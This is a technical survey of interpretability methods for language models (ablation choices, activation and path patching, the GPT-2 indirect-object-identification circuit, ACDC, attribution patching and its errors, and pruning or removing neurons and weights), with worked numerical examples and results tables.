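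The main objection to zero ablation is that zero is an arbitrary value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but concedes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral, and repeats the experiments with mean ablation. If an activation is close to 3 on every input, the later layers were trained only with values near 3, so setting it to zero may wreck the output even if the activation carries no information about the prompt. Adding random noise to the token embeddings can also push activations outside their normal range.

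Calling zero the strictest test is also questionable because zero is only one value, and a circuit can happen to work well with it. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), for example, keeping a comparison set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and zeroing the rest preserved accuracy well, and for several languages better than keeping the proposed circuit did. Yet removing the comparison set did far less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have helped by removing interference from some of them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a demanding alternative, in which an irrelevant node must be replaceable with any value it takes on ordinary training text. In the paper's early experiments, this requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

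The choice of replacement value also affects which components look important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each one alone, and tested whether the ranking picked out known backup heads. These heads take over when other heads fail, which makes them a hard case for any method that removes one head at a time. The score is the probability that a random backup head ranks above a random other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Zero ablation scored lowest at 0.603, followed by resample ablation at 0.691, noise with a matched mean and spread at 0.699, and mean ablation at 0.753.

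### What a cosine similarity can show

Yu and colleagues argue that other replacement values retain traces of the input. To support this, they measured how much ablation changes the vector passing along each edge in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on normal prompts and on versions with the key tokens altered, then computed the cosine similarity between the clean and ablated vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

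| Task | Mean ablation | Interchange ablation | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.943 | 0.996 | 0.597 |
| Grammatical agreement | 0.878 | 0.907 | 0.582 |
| Factual recall | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.556 |

Interchange ablation is another name for resample ablation. Here, the replacement values come from the altered prompt. Yu and colleagues conclude that an edge "removed" this way may still transmit much information about the task.

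The numbers don't establish that. Write the clean vector as c + t, where c is the same for every IOI prompt and t depends on the names, and assume for simplicity that the two parts are perpendicular. An ideal mean ablation removes t completely and leaves c. The cosine similarity between c + t and c is

|c| / √(|c|² + |t|²)

which equals 0.943 when t is about 35% as long as c. A similarity of 0.943 is therefore compatible with the loss of everything that depended on the names.

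For interchange ablation, suppose the altered prompt reverses the part about the names, giving c − t. The similarity is then

(|c|² − |t|²) / (|c|² + |t|²)

and it equals 0.996 when t is about 4.5% as long as c. A later head that ignores c and amplifies t would receive exactly the opposite signal, even though the two vectors are nearly identical by this measure.

The last column suggests that the constant part is large. Unrelated sentences still have a similarity of almost 0.6, so much of each vector has nothing to do with IOI. The averages may also include token positions before the altered word, where the similarity would be exactly 1 because GPT-2's activations at a token don't depend on later tokens.

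A better test would be to train a classifier to predict the right name from the ablated activations. The classifier has to fail if the replacement values come from three-name prompts with independently chosen names, because those values have no connection to the original names. If the altered prompt instead keeps both names and changes only which one repeats, the classifier can at least narrow the answer to those two names.

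Yu and colleagues have a point here, although the cosine similarities don't support it. Li and Janson distinguish between total and partial ablation. A total ablation uses a replacement value that is statistically independent of the input, such as zero, the mean, or a value from a randomly chosen prompt. Using a value from a matched counterpart of the same prompt is only a partial ablation, because the counterpart shares words with the original and may contain useful information about it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports a practical problem of this kind. In early experiments with the paper's own models, activation patching made it easy to get good scores but produced unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation led to much more complete ones.

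### Fitting the constant

Li and Janson separate two reasons why replacing an activation can hurt. The first, deletion, is the loss of information that the model was using. The second, spoofing, is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or leaves it with a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Someone measuring a component's importance wants to measure deletion. Their proposal, optimal ablation, is to use the constant that does the least damage:

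a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output when the component is set to a, and L measures the distance between them, such as KL divergence. The average is over the prompts for the task.

A small example shows how this differs from the mean. Suppose x₁ is 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the other half, and a later unit outputs x₁ − 4 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The correct outputs are then 0 and 6. Measure the damage by squared error:

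| Replacement | Output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 18 |
| Resample | 0 or 6 | 18 |
| Mean (5) | 1 | 13 |
| Optimal (7) | 3 | 9 |

Without x₁, nothing distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, so the best output is 3, halfway between the correct ones. Deleting x₁ therefore makes an error of 9 unavoidable. Spoofing accounts for the extra 4 under mean ablation and the extra 9 under zero or resample ablation.

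No total ablation can do less damage than the optimal constant, a*. A random replacement that is independent of the prompt is a mixture of constants, so its average damage is an average of the damage from each constant, which can't be lower than the smallest one. There is no formula for a* in a real transformer, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by stochastic gradient descent on batches of prompts.

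They compared the methods on each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By their definition, spoofing therefore accounts for almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation for a typical component. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking obtained with a matched three-name prompt. The rank correlation was 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

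The choice of replacement value matters for whole circuits too. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits with each value. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best one with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compares much better with the search results under optimal ablation. Under the other three values, searches found smaller circuits with 84–85% less divergence than the manual circuit, while under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less.

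Li and Janson take this as a sign that older tests underrated the hand-made circuit. They may be right, but fitted constants can also replace some of what the circuit computes. Syed's fixed vectors for Qwen showed that constants alone can change behaviour a great deal. When a researcher ablates thousands of edges and fits the constants jointly, a low divergence may partly reflect what the constants supply. Because they are the same on every prompt, they can supply anything that all the prompts need, but not which name is right on a particular one. Optimal ablation is therefore useful for finding which parts distinguish Mary from John, but it gives little evidence about whether a circuit could run alone.

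Using optimal constants also takes more computation. The best constants depend on which edges are in the circuit, so a search that removes edges one at a time would have to refit them at every step. Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants once beforehand and used them to score edges with a fast approximation to patching. They then tested the circuits at many sizes with matched contrast prompts, measuring each method's average distance from perfect faithfulness, where 0 is best. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits found with contrast prompts scored 0.03, those found with means 0.29 and those found with optimal constants 0.30.

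Contrast prompts did far better in this comparison, but they had an advantage because the test also used them. Mueller and colleagues say they expected the method that matched the test to do better. Their benchmark also includes a check without this advantage, which uses a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, so they could compare each method's edges with the correct ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and contrast prompts 0.73.

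## Activation patching and its faster approximations

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. For IOI, the clean prompt can be the running example, with the answer "Mary", and the corrupted prompt can be the version in which Mary gives the drink, with the answer "John". To test one component at one token position, a researcher runs the model three times and computes a score (the numbers here are invented):

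1. Run the clean prompt, save all the activations, and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". Suppose it is 3.0.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the same difference, still with "Mary" first. Suppose it is −3.0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the chosen activation with its value from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual from there. Suppose the difference is now −1.2.
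4. Divide the change by the full gap between the two prompts: (−1.2 − (−3.0)) / (3.0 − (−3.0)) = 0.3.

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the answer. The experimenter then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every component and position of interest.

A score of 0.5 may mean only that the patch wiped out the model's preference. With a symmetrical pair like this one, that brings the logit difference to 0, halfway between the clean and corrupted values, as *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) points out. GPT-2 small also has a fixed bias of about one logit towards "John", the more common name. Averaging over pairs with the names swapped cancels this bias.

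Patching the whole residual stream at one position gives a rough map of where the information is. In Nanda's experiment, the first nine tokens were the same in both prompts, so patching there changed nothing. Patching was effective at the second "John" in the early layers and at the final "to" in the late ones, with the change happening around layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0). This shows where the information about the repeated name travels, but not how the model uses it. A model that carries "John" to the last position and then copies every name except that one could produce the same map.

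### Restoring and inserting

The procedure above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is enough to bring the answer back. The reverse experiment inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the two can disagree, using components A and B that both feed a third component, C:

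| | C needs both A and B (AND) | C needs only one of them (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Restore clean A in a corrupted run | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer returns |
| Insert corrupted A into a clean run | The answer breaks | No effect, because B still works |

Restoring clean activations one component at a time therefore misses both inputs of an AND, while inserting corrupted activations one at a time misses both inputs of an OR. Backup heads create something close to an OR in real models, although they usually compensate only partially. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where backups made up about 70% of the lost contribution, leaving about 30% for the experiment to detect.

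A component's depth also affects what patching it shows. A late component's clean activation already reflects the clean values of everything before it, so restoring it alone can bring back the answer while every earlier component stays corrupted. A successful restoration therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, and the rest may lie upstream.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, search for a circuit by both insertion and restoration, then use the disagreement between the two searches to sort the edges. Edges that only insertion finds belong to ANDs, edges that only restoration finds belong to ORs, and edges that both find make contributions that add up. The two searches must be equally strict, or additive edges end up in the wrong group. In their experiments, ORs typically joined backup paths for the same function, and ANDs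 often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary.

### Path patching and the published IOI circuit

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their IOI study, limits the effect of a patch to chosen receivers. To test the direct path from head A to head B:

1. Run the original prompt and a contrast prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt with A's output replaced by its contrast value and every other attention head held at its original output. Record the input that B would now receive.
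3. Run the original prompt once more, give B that input, and let everything after B recompute.

Wang and colleagues used three-name prompts for the contrast and let the MLP layers recompute in step 2, so their "direct" paths include ones that pass through MLPs. The method can distinguish whether A affects the answer only through B or affects it directly while B amplifies the effect, two cases that look the same under ordinary patching.

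They began at the logits and worked backwards. Corrupting the direct path from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer 9, head 6 and so on, counting from 0) to the logits lowered the logit difference a lot, while doing the same for 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then looked for heads that affect the queries of the first group, which led to 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and for heads that affect the values of those. The result has seven types of head, described here for the sentence in which John gives the drink:

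| Type | Active at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "and" | First "John" | Copies information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | Second "John" | "and" | Gives a similar signal, using the output of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
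| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | "to" | Varies | Takes over if the name movers are removed |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. The evidence is most direct for the name movers, which put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. Their value and output matrices also copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues fed name tokens through those matrices, the same name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

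Wang and colleagues did not expect to find backup heads. When they removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, and path patching on the model without them revealed other heads performing the same function. They added the eight strongest to the circuit. Patching the intact model would have given little reason to include these heads, so they are an example of the OR problem in a real network.

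The main experiments also never intervened on the MLP layers, so the circuit explains how 26 attention heads move the names around but very little about what the MLPs do. The MLPs are necessary, though. Removing any single MLP layer except the first left performance good, but removing all of them after the first made the model fail.

The account says the model finds the answer by detecting duplicates, and it correctly predicted that repeating "Mary" as well would confuse the model. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

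### ACDC's search over edges

Finding that circuit took a lot of manual work. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step with ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It starts with the whole graph and deletes edges greedily:

1. Start at the output node and take one of its incoming edges.
2. Replace the value on that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, keeping all earlier deletions in place.
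3. Measure the KL divergence from the full model. If this deletion raised it by less than a threshold τ, make the deletion permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to earlier nodes.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the deletions so far have brought the KL divergence to 0.20. If deleting the next edge increases it by 0.03, to 0.23, the deletion is kept. If deleting the edge after that increases it by 0.08, to 0.31, that edge is restored. The threshold limits each rise separately, so many small rises can still add up to a large divergence. Raising τ gives a smaller circuit.

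A greedy search keeps only one input to an OR, where either A or B is enough to produce the output. If ACDC tests the edge from A first, it removes that edge because B is still enough. The edge from B is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. Testing the edge from B first would keep the edge from A instead. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the order affected their results.

The best-known result in "Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" concerns prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit illustrated in the paper, every head ACDC kept was also in the published circuit. However, the method was very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts and failed in some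 settings. Researchers wanted an approximation mainly because ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it considers.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient. Let f(a) be the score on the clean prompt when one component's activation is a and the later layers recompute. If a′ is the corrupted activation, the exact effect of inserting it is f(a′) − f(a). For a small change, calculus gives

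f(a′) ≈ f(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇f(a)

where ∇f(a) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the score with respect to each number in a. Subtracting f(a) from both sides leaves

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇f(a)

Suppose a component's activation has only two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 3) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.8, −0.3). Inserting the corrupted activation changes these numbers by (−1.5, 2), so the estimated change in the logit difference is −1.5 × 0.8 + 2 × (−0.3) = −1.8.

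One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible patch between two prompts. Nanda described the version that patches clean activations into the corrupted run, which multiplies the gradient on the corrupted run by the clean activation minus the corrupted one.

Nanda found in 2023 that the estimates for IOI in GPT-2 small were good for heads' outputs, queries, keys and values, but bad for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream. Patching the whole stream is a large change, and a straight-line estimate is only reliable for small ones. Nanda also suspected layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each attention and MLP layer, because it makes the effect of a change depend on the size of the rest of the stream. That explanation now looks incomplete, because *Transformers Don't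 Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that the estimates for the residual stream were about equally poor in GPT-2 small and in a version fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation.

### Edges and saturation

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same estimate to edges. Corrupting the edge from u to v changes v's input by exactly the change in u's output, so the score for the edge is

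(corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the score with respect to v's input)

Edge attribution patching (EAP) averages the absolute value of this estimate over many prompt pairs and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Syed and colleagues used logit difference and similar task metrics. KL divergence doesn't work because it is at its minimum in the unaltered model, so every gradient is zero and all edges tie.

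A gradient can also be zero when the score is not at a minimum. Suppose the logit difference is 1.5 × a while an activation a is below 2, and stays at 3.0 above that because a later part of the model saturates. If a is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the gradient on the clean prompt is zero, but inserting the corrupted value lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.

| Method | Slope used | Estimated effect of a change of −5 |
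|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | None | −3.0 |
| Gradient at the clean value | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted value | 1.5 | −7.5 |
| Average gradient at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 | 0.6 | −3.0 |

At 5 the function is flat, or saturated, so attribution patching estimates zero effect for a component responsible for the entire answer. Taking the gradient at the other end makes the estimate 2.5 times too large. Integrated gradients averages the slope between the two ends, which gives the correct estimate.

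*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which applies this averaging to edges. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it, the method mixes the clean and corrupted prompts' input embeddings in several proportions, runs the model on each mixture, and averages the gradients. It then multiplies the average by the change in u's output, as before. Mixing the inputs changes every activation in the model at once, whereas an exact patch changes only one. EAP-IG is therefore not guaranteed to converge to the exact effect of each patch, however many mixtures it uses.

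Mixing the clean and corrupted inputs can help with an OR. Let C = min(A + B, 1), where A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. On the clean run, A + B is above the limit, so both gradients are 0 and plain EAP misses both edges. Chen and colleagues also found that inserting corrupted values with a linear estimate finds none of an OR's edges, while a greedy search finds some. With the inputs mixed, A and B rise together and C reaches its limit halfway, so the average gradient is 0.5 for each. A and B therefore each get half the credit, even though corrupting either one alone has no effect.

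Several later methods change how the gradient is computed or where:

- EAP-GP follows a path adapted to the model's own output in place of a straight line. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, put its cost at about twice that of EAP-IG and still recommend EAP-IG as the default.
- Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, it replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer.
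- Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, object that existing methods assume a circuit is the same at every token position. Their variant, PEAP, scores connections across positions, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The difference matters for IOI, where the duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and the name movers at "to".

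### How close the estimates come

In 2024, Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered the published IOI and Greater-Than circuits better than ACDC did, although ACDC with KL divergence did better on the docstring task. Yet when they compared EAP's scores with exact patching on that task, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, so they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

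The slope doesn't show that, because in a simple regression it equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the estimated and exact effects must have had almost the same spread. The line is shallow because the estimates are noisy. A method with noisy estimates can still recover circuits well, since it only has to rank edges inside the circuit above edges outside it. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference circuits, which were made by hand, are imperfect.

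Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, made a broader comparison, with 14 combinations of model and task. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. They also tested a correction that takes curvature into account:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇f(a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀH(a′ − a)

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. The table gives some of their errors for attention heads and other components. Unlike EAP-IG, integrated gradients here follows each component's own path from a to a′.

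| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Not run |

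A single correction overshoots badly for Pythia because the patch is too large a change for the formula. It would also do nothing in the saturated example above, because the slope and curvature are both zero at a = 5. Splitting the patch into steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at each one fixes both problems.

With enough steps, integrated gradients along a component's own path and the stepwise correction must both approach the exact effect. In the factual-recall results for Gemma-2-2B, the two methods agree almost perfectly with each other, yet both are about 40% away from the supposedly exact answer. This suggests that some of the remaining error comes from a mismatch between the quantities being compared, so the factual-recall rows are weak evidence about how well attribution patching handles that task.

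The errors in the table matter less to someone who only wants a list of important heads. On GPT-2 IOI, plain attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects. It missed head 4.11, which ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, so verifying only the 20 highest estimates would not have found it. Zhang and Wang propose comparing the size of the curvature term with the size of the estimate, and rechecking components where the ratio is high. In a test on Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that far off.

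Exact patching can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt many errors have the same sign. They patched a small sample of components exactly, took the median error, and shifted the remaining estimates by that amount. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to exactly patch the neurons with the highest estimates. It hardly changed which neurons ranked in the top ten, since both methods found nearly all of them.

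Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so corrections learned on some prompts can sometimes reduce the error in a component's average estimate on others. These corrections cut the error by 75–79% on factual completion but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues think the increase reflects how they chose which components to measure.

The approximation fails most clearly outside language models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared exact and estimated effects in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation was 0.09 and not statistically significant. For changes to directions in the instruction, the estimate was strongly positive while the exact effect was negative. A good match on GPT-2 small is therefore weak evidence that the estimates will be accurate on a different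 architecture, and it makes sense to patch a random sample of components exactly before trusting the estimates for the rest.

### One position and one contrast

Exact patching can also separate two kinds of information that the same head writes, which zeroing weights can't do. The duplicate-token and induction heads could be sending the S-inhibition heads information about which name was repeated or where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the position information was different. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that they got from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop. The heads apparently pass on a pointer to the first "John" and very little about the name itself.

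Zeroing the heads' output matrices would have removed both kinds of information at every position, so the damage wouldn't have shown which kind mattered. With patching, the heads still write a value that the model produces on a real sentence, and everything the model computed before that point is unchanged.

However, the conclusion applies only to the contrast tested and does not show what the same heads do in text unrelated to John and Mary.

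## Removing one part at a time and comparing the damage across datasets

Activation patching shows what a head does on a particular pair of prompts. To find out whether the head matters for anything else, a researcher can remove it and measure the damage on several kinds of text:

1. Choose a target dataset, such as IOI prompts, and several control datasets, such as encyclopedia articles, code and dialogue.
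2. Measure the intact model's loss on each. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct next token, averaged over tokens. Its unit is the nat.
3. Remove one part, by zeroing its weights or replacing its output, and measure every loss again.
4. Restore that part and go on to the next.
5. Rank the parts by how much the loss rose on the target compared with the controls.

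Here is the calculation for three heads and two datasets, with invented numbers:

| | Loss on IOI | Rise | Loss on general text | Rise | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.70 | | 3.3000 | | | |
| Without head P | 1.10 | 0.40 | 3.3100 | 0.0100 | 0.39 | 40 |
| Without head Q | 1.60 | 0.90 | 4.2000 | 0.9000 | 0 | 1 |
| Without head R | 0.72 | 0.02 | 3.3001 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 200 |

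Removing head Q damages IOI performance the most, but it hurts general text just as much, so Q probably does something the model needs for almost any prediction. Head P looks specific to IOI. Head R has the highest ratio of IOI damage to general-text damage, even though removing it changes almost nothing, because the denominator is so close to zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator fixes this. With 0.05, the ratios become 6.7 for P, 0.9 for Q and 0.4 for R.

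Even P may be less specific to IOI than it looks, because the IOI loss covers one token per prompt, while the loss on general text averages over every token. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that a head contributes strongly to the right answer on only a small share of tokens, so they studied each head on its top 2%. Suppose removing P raises the loss by 1 nat on one in a hundred general-text tokens and has no effect on the rest. The average rise is then 0.01, as in the table, even though P contributes more to those tokens than to IOI. Listing the general-text tokens with the largest rises would reveal this without any extra runs.

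The choice of controls matters for the same reason. If P copies any word that appeared earlier, removing it will hurt performance on code, which is full of repeated names. Testing only on short, unrelated sentences would miss this, because few words in them repeat.

Researchers can measure damage by comparing the altered model's predictions with the correct answer or, as Li and Janson do, with the intact model's predictions. The choice matters when a part makes the model's predictions worse. Removing that part brings the predictions closer to the correct answer, so the first comparison gives negative damage, but the second gives positive damage because the predictions have moved away from the originals.

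### Head pruning in 2019

Early removal studies mostly measured how many attention heads a model could do without. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads one at a time in an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per attention layer. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, which reads the English source text, only 8 changed the score significantly when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 improved it.

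Michel and colleagues repeated the experiment on translation data from a different domain. The effects of removing each head correlated above 0.5 between the two datasets, and the most important heads tended to be the same. They took this as a sign that some heads are "universally" important. Since both datasets test translation, though, the result doesn't show which of these heads matter for text in general and which matter only for translation.

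It would be easy to conclude that the other 88 encoder heads are useless. But when Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model cumulatively, performance held up only until about 20% were gone, and then dropped sharply. For BERT, a model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the limit was about 40%. They chose the order of removal with a gradient score:

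importance of head h = average of |z · ∇L(z)|

Here z is the head's output and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to z. This score is the absolute value of the attribution patching estimate with zero as the replacement value, and it predates Nanda's post on attribution patching by four years. Ranking heads by this score gave a better removal order than ranking them by the damage measured when each was removed alone, which suggests that single removals miss something.

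Some layers also depended on having several heads much more than others did. Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in one layer at a time. This did little damage in most layers, but in the last layer of attention from the translation to the source sentence, it lowered BLEU by more than 13 points.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed more heads by learning which ones to switch off together. They removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model with a loss of only 0.15 BLEU, and the heads with recognisable roles were removed last. A later theoretical study, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), found a similar surplus of heads in a simplified attention model, which needed roughly one head for each hidden feature in the data.

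### Neurons that matter for code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used a target and a control to remove an ability on purpose. Their main target was code, and their control was the Pile, a large collection of general text from which they filtered out most of the code. They scored each neuron by

score = (average |activation| on code) / (average |activation| on the Pile + ε)

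where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on the Pile scores about 6, and one that averages 0.6 on both scores about 1. They deleted the top-scoring 2% of neurons by zeroing their incoming and outgoing weights, recomputed the scores in the altered model, and repeated this for 50 steps.

In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, removing selected neurons reduced accuracy on code by about 35% and accuracy on the Pile by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by 80%, accuracy on the Pile fell by about 20%. A 64-fold increase in perplexity (e raised to the loss) on code came with a 2-fold increase on the Pile, which means the loss rose by 4.2 nats on code and 0.7 on the Pile. These neurons were therefore fairly specific to code but far from exclusive to it. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text.

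It made a big difference which unit was removed. Pochinkov and Schoots compared removing MLP neurons with removing single dimensions inside attention heads. They measured the largest gap they could produce between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on the Pile. In OPT-1.3B the gap was 59.6 points for MLP neurons and 28.4 for attention dimensions, while in Pythia-1.4B the two were almost equal. Removing whole heads worked less well than either.

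The score compares how active a neuron is on each dataset, but doesn't measure the damage from deleting it. A neuron can be very active on code even if no later layer uses its output. It can also be equally active on both datasets but take different values, and *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) builds on such differences between distributions. The evidence that Pochinkov and Schoots found code neurons comes from the losses they measured after deletion. The score takes little compute, since ranking every neuron requires one pass over each dataset.

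*Math Neurosurgery* (2024) applied the same idea to individual weights. It set to zero the weights that were important for maths problems but not for control tasks. This wiped out performance on the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and left scores on general knowledge and reading comprehension largely unchanged. The method separated maths from the controls better than rival methods, even when it used a single maths problem to choose the weights.

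These results are good evidence that the model needs the deleted weights for maths, but weaker evidence that those weights do the maths. A benchmark score also collapses when the model can no longer set out its working or state a final answer.

### Memorised text and loss curvature

A researcher can also choose what to remove without a target dataset, then see which tasks the model does worse on. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) does this for text that a model has memorised word for word. It ranks directions in the weights by the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

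Earlier work had found that memorised examples have high curvature, because small changes to the weights break them. Merullo and colleagues pointed out that averaging over many examples reverses this, so the directions in the weights behind memorised passages should look flat. For example, if one direction has a curvature of 1 on every text, and another has a curvature of 50 on a single memorised passage in ten thousand texts and 0 on the rest, their average curvatures are 1 and 0.005.

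They applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open model with published training data:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each MLP weight matrix W, they recorded the inputs and the gradients of the loss with respect to the outputs.
2. They found the main directions among the inputs, v₁, v₂ and so on, with strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on. They did the same for the gradients, giving directions uᵢ with strengths λᵢ.
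3. They rewrote W as a sum of pieces, Cᵢⱼ·uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Each piece reads one input direction and writes one output direction.
4. They estimated the average curvature of each piece as λᵢ × μⱼ, kept the highest pieces until these held 60% of the total, and set the others to zero.

They made this edit to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The table compares the edit with two alternatives. One splits the matrices by singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs no data, and drops the smallest pieces. The other trains a mask on examples of the passages to forget.

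| | Intact | Curvature edit | SVD edit | Trained mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages still recited | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Memorised historical quotations still recited | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

The trained mask worked well on the kind of passage used to train it but poorly on quotations, which were not used in training. The curvature edit worked on both, although Merullo and colleagues used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. The SVD edit did about equally well, so this table alone is weak evidence that curvature is the right way to rank directions. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of quotations survived the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% for the SVD edit.

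The curvature edit damaged some tasks more than others. The model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions where the prompt contained the answer. It kept 74–86% on questions it had to answer from its own knowledge, and only 66–74% on maths. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original, up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

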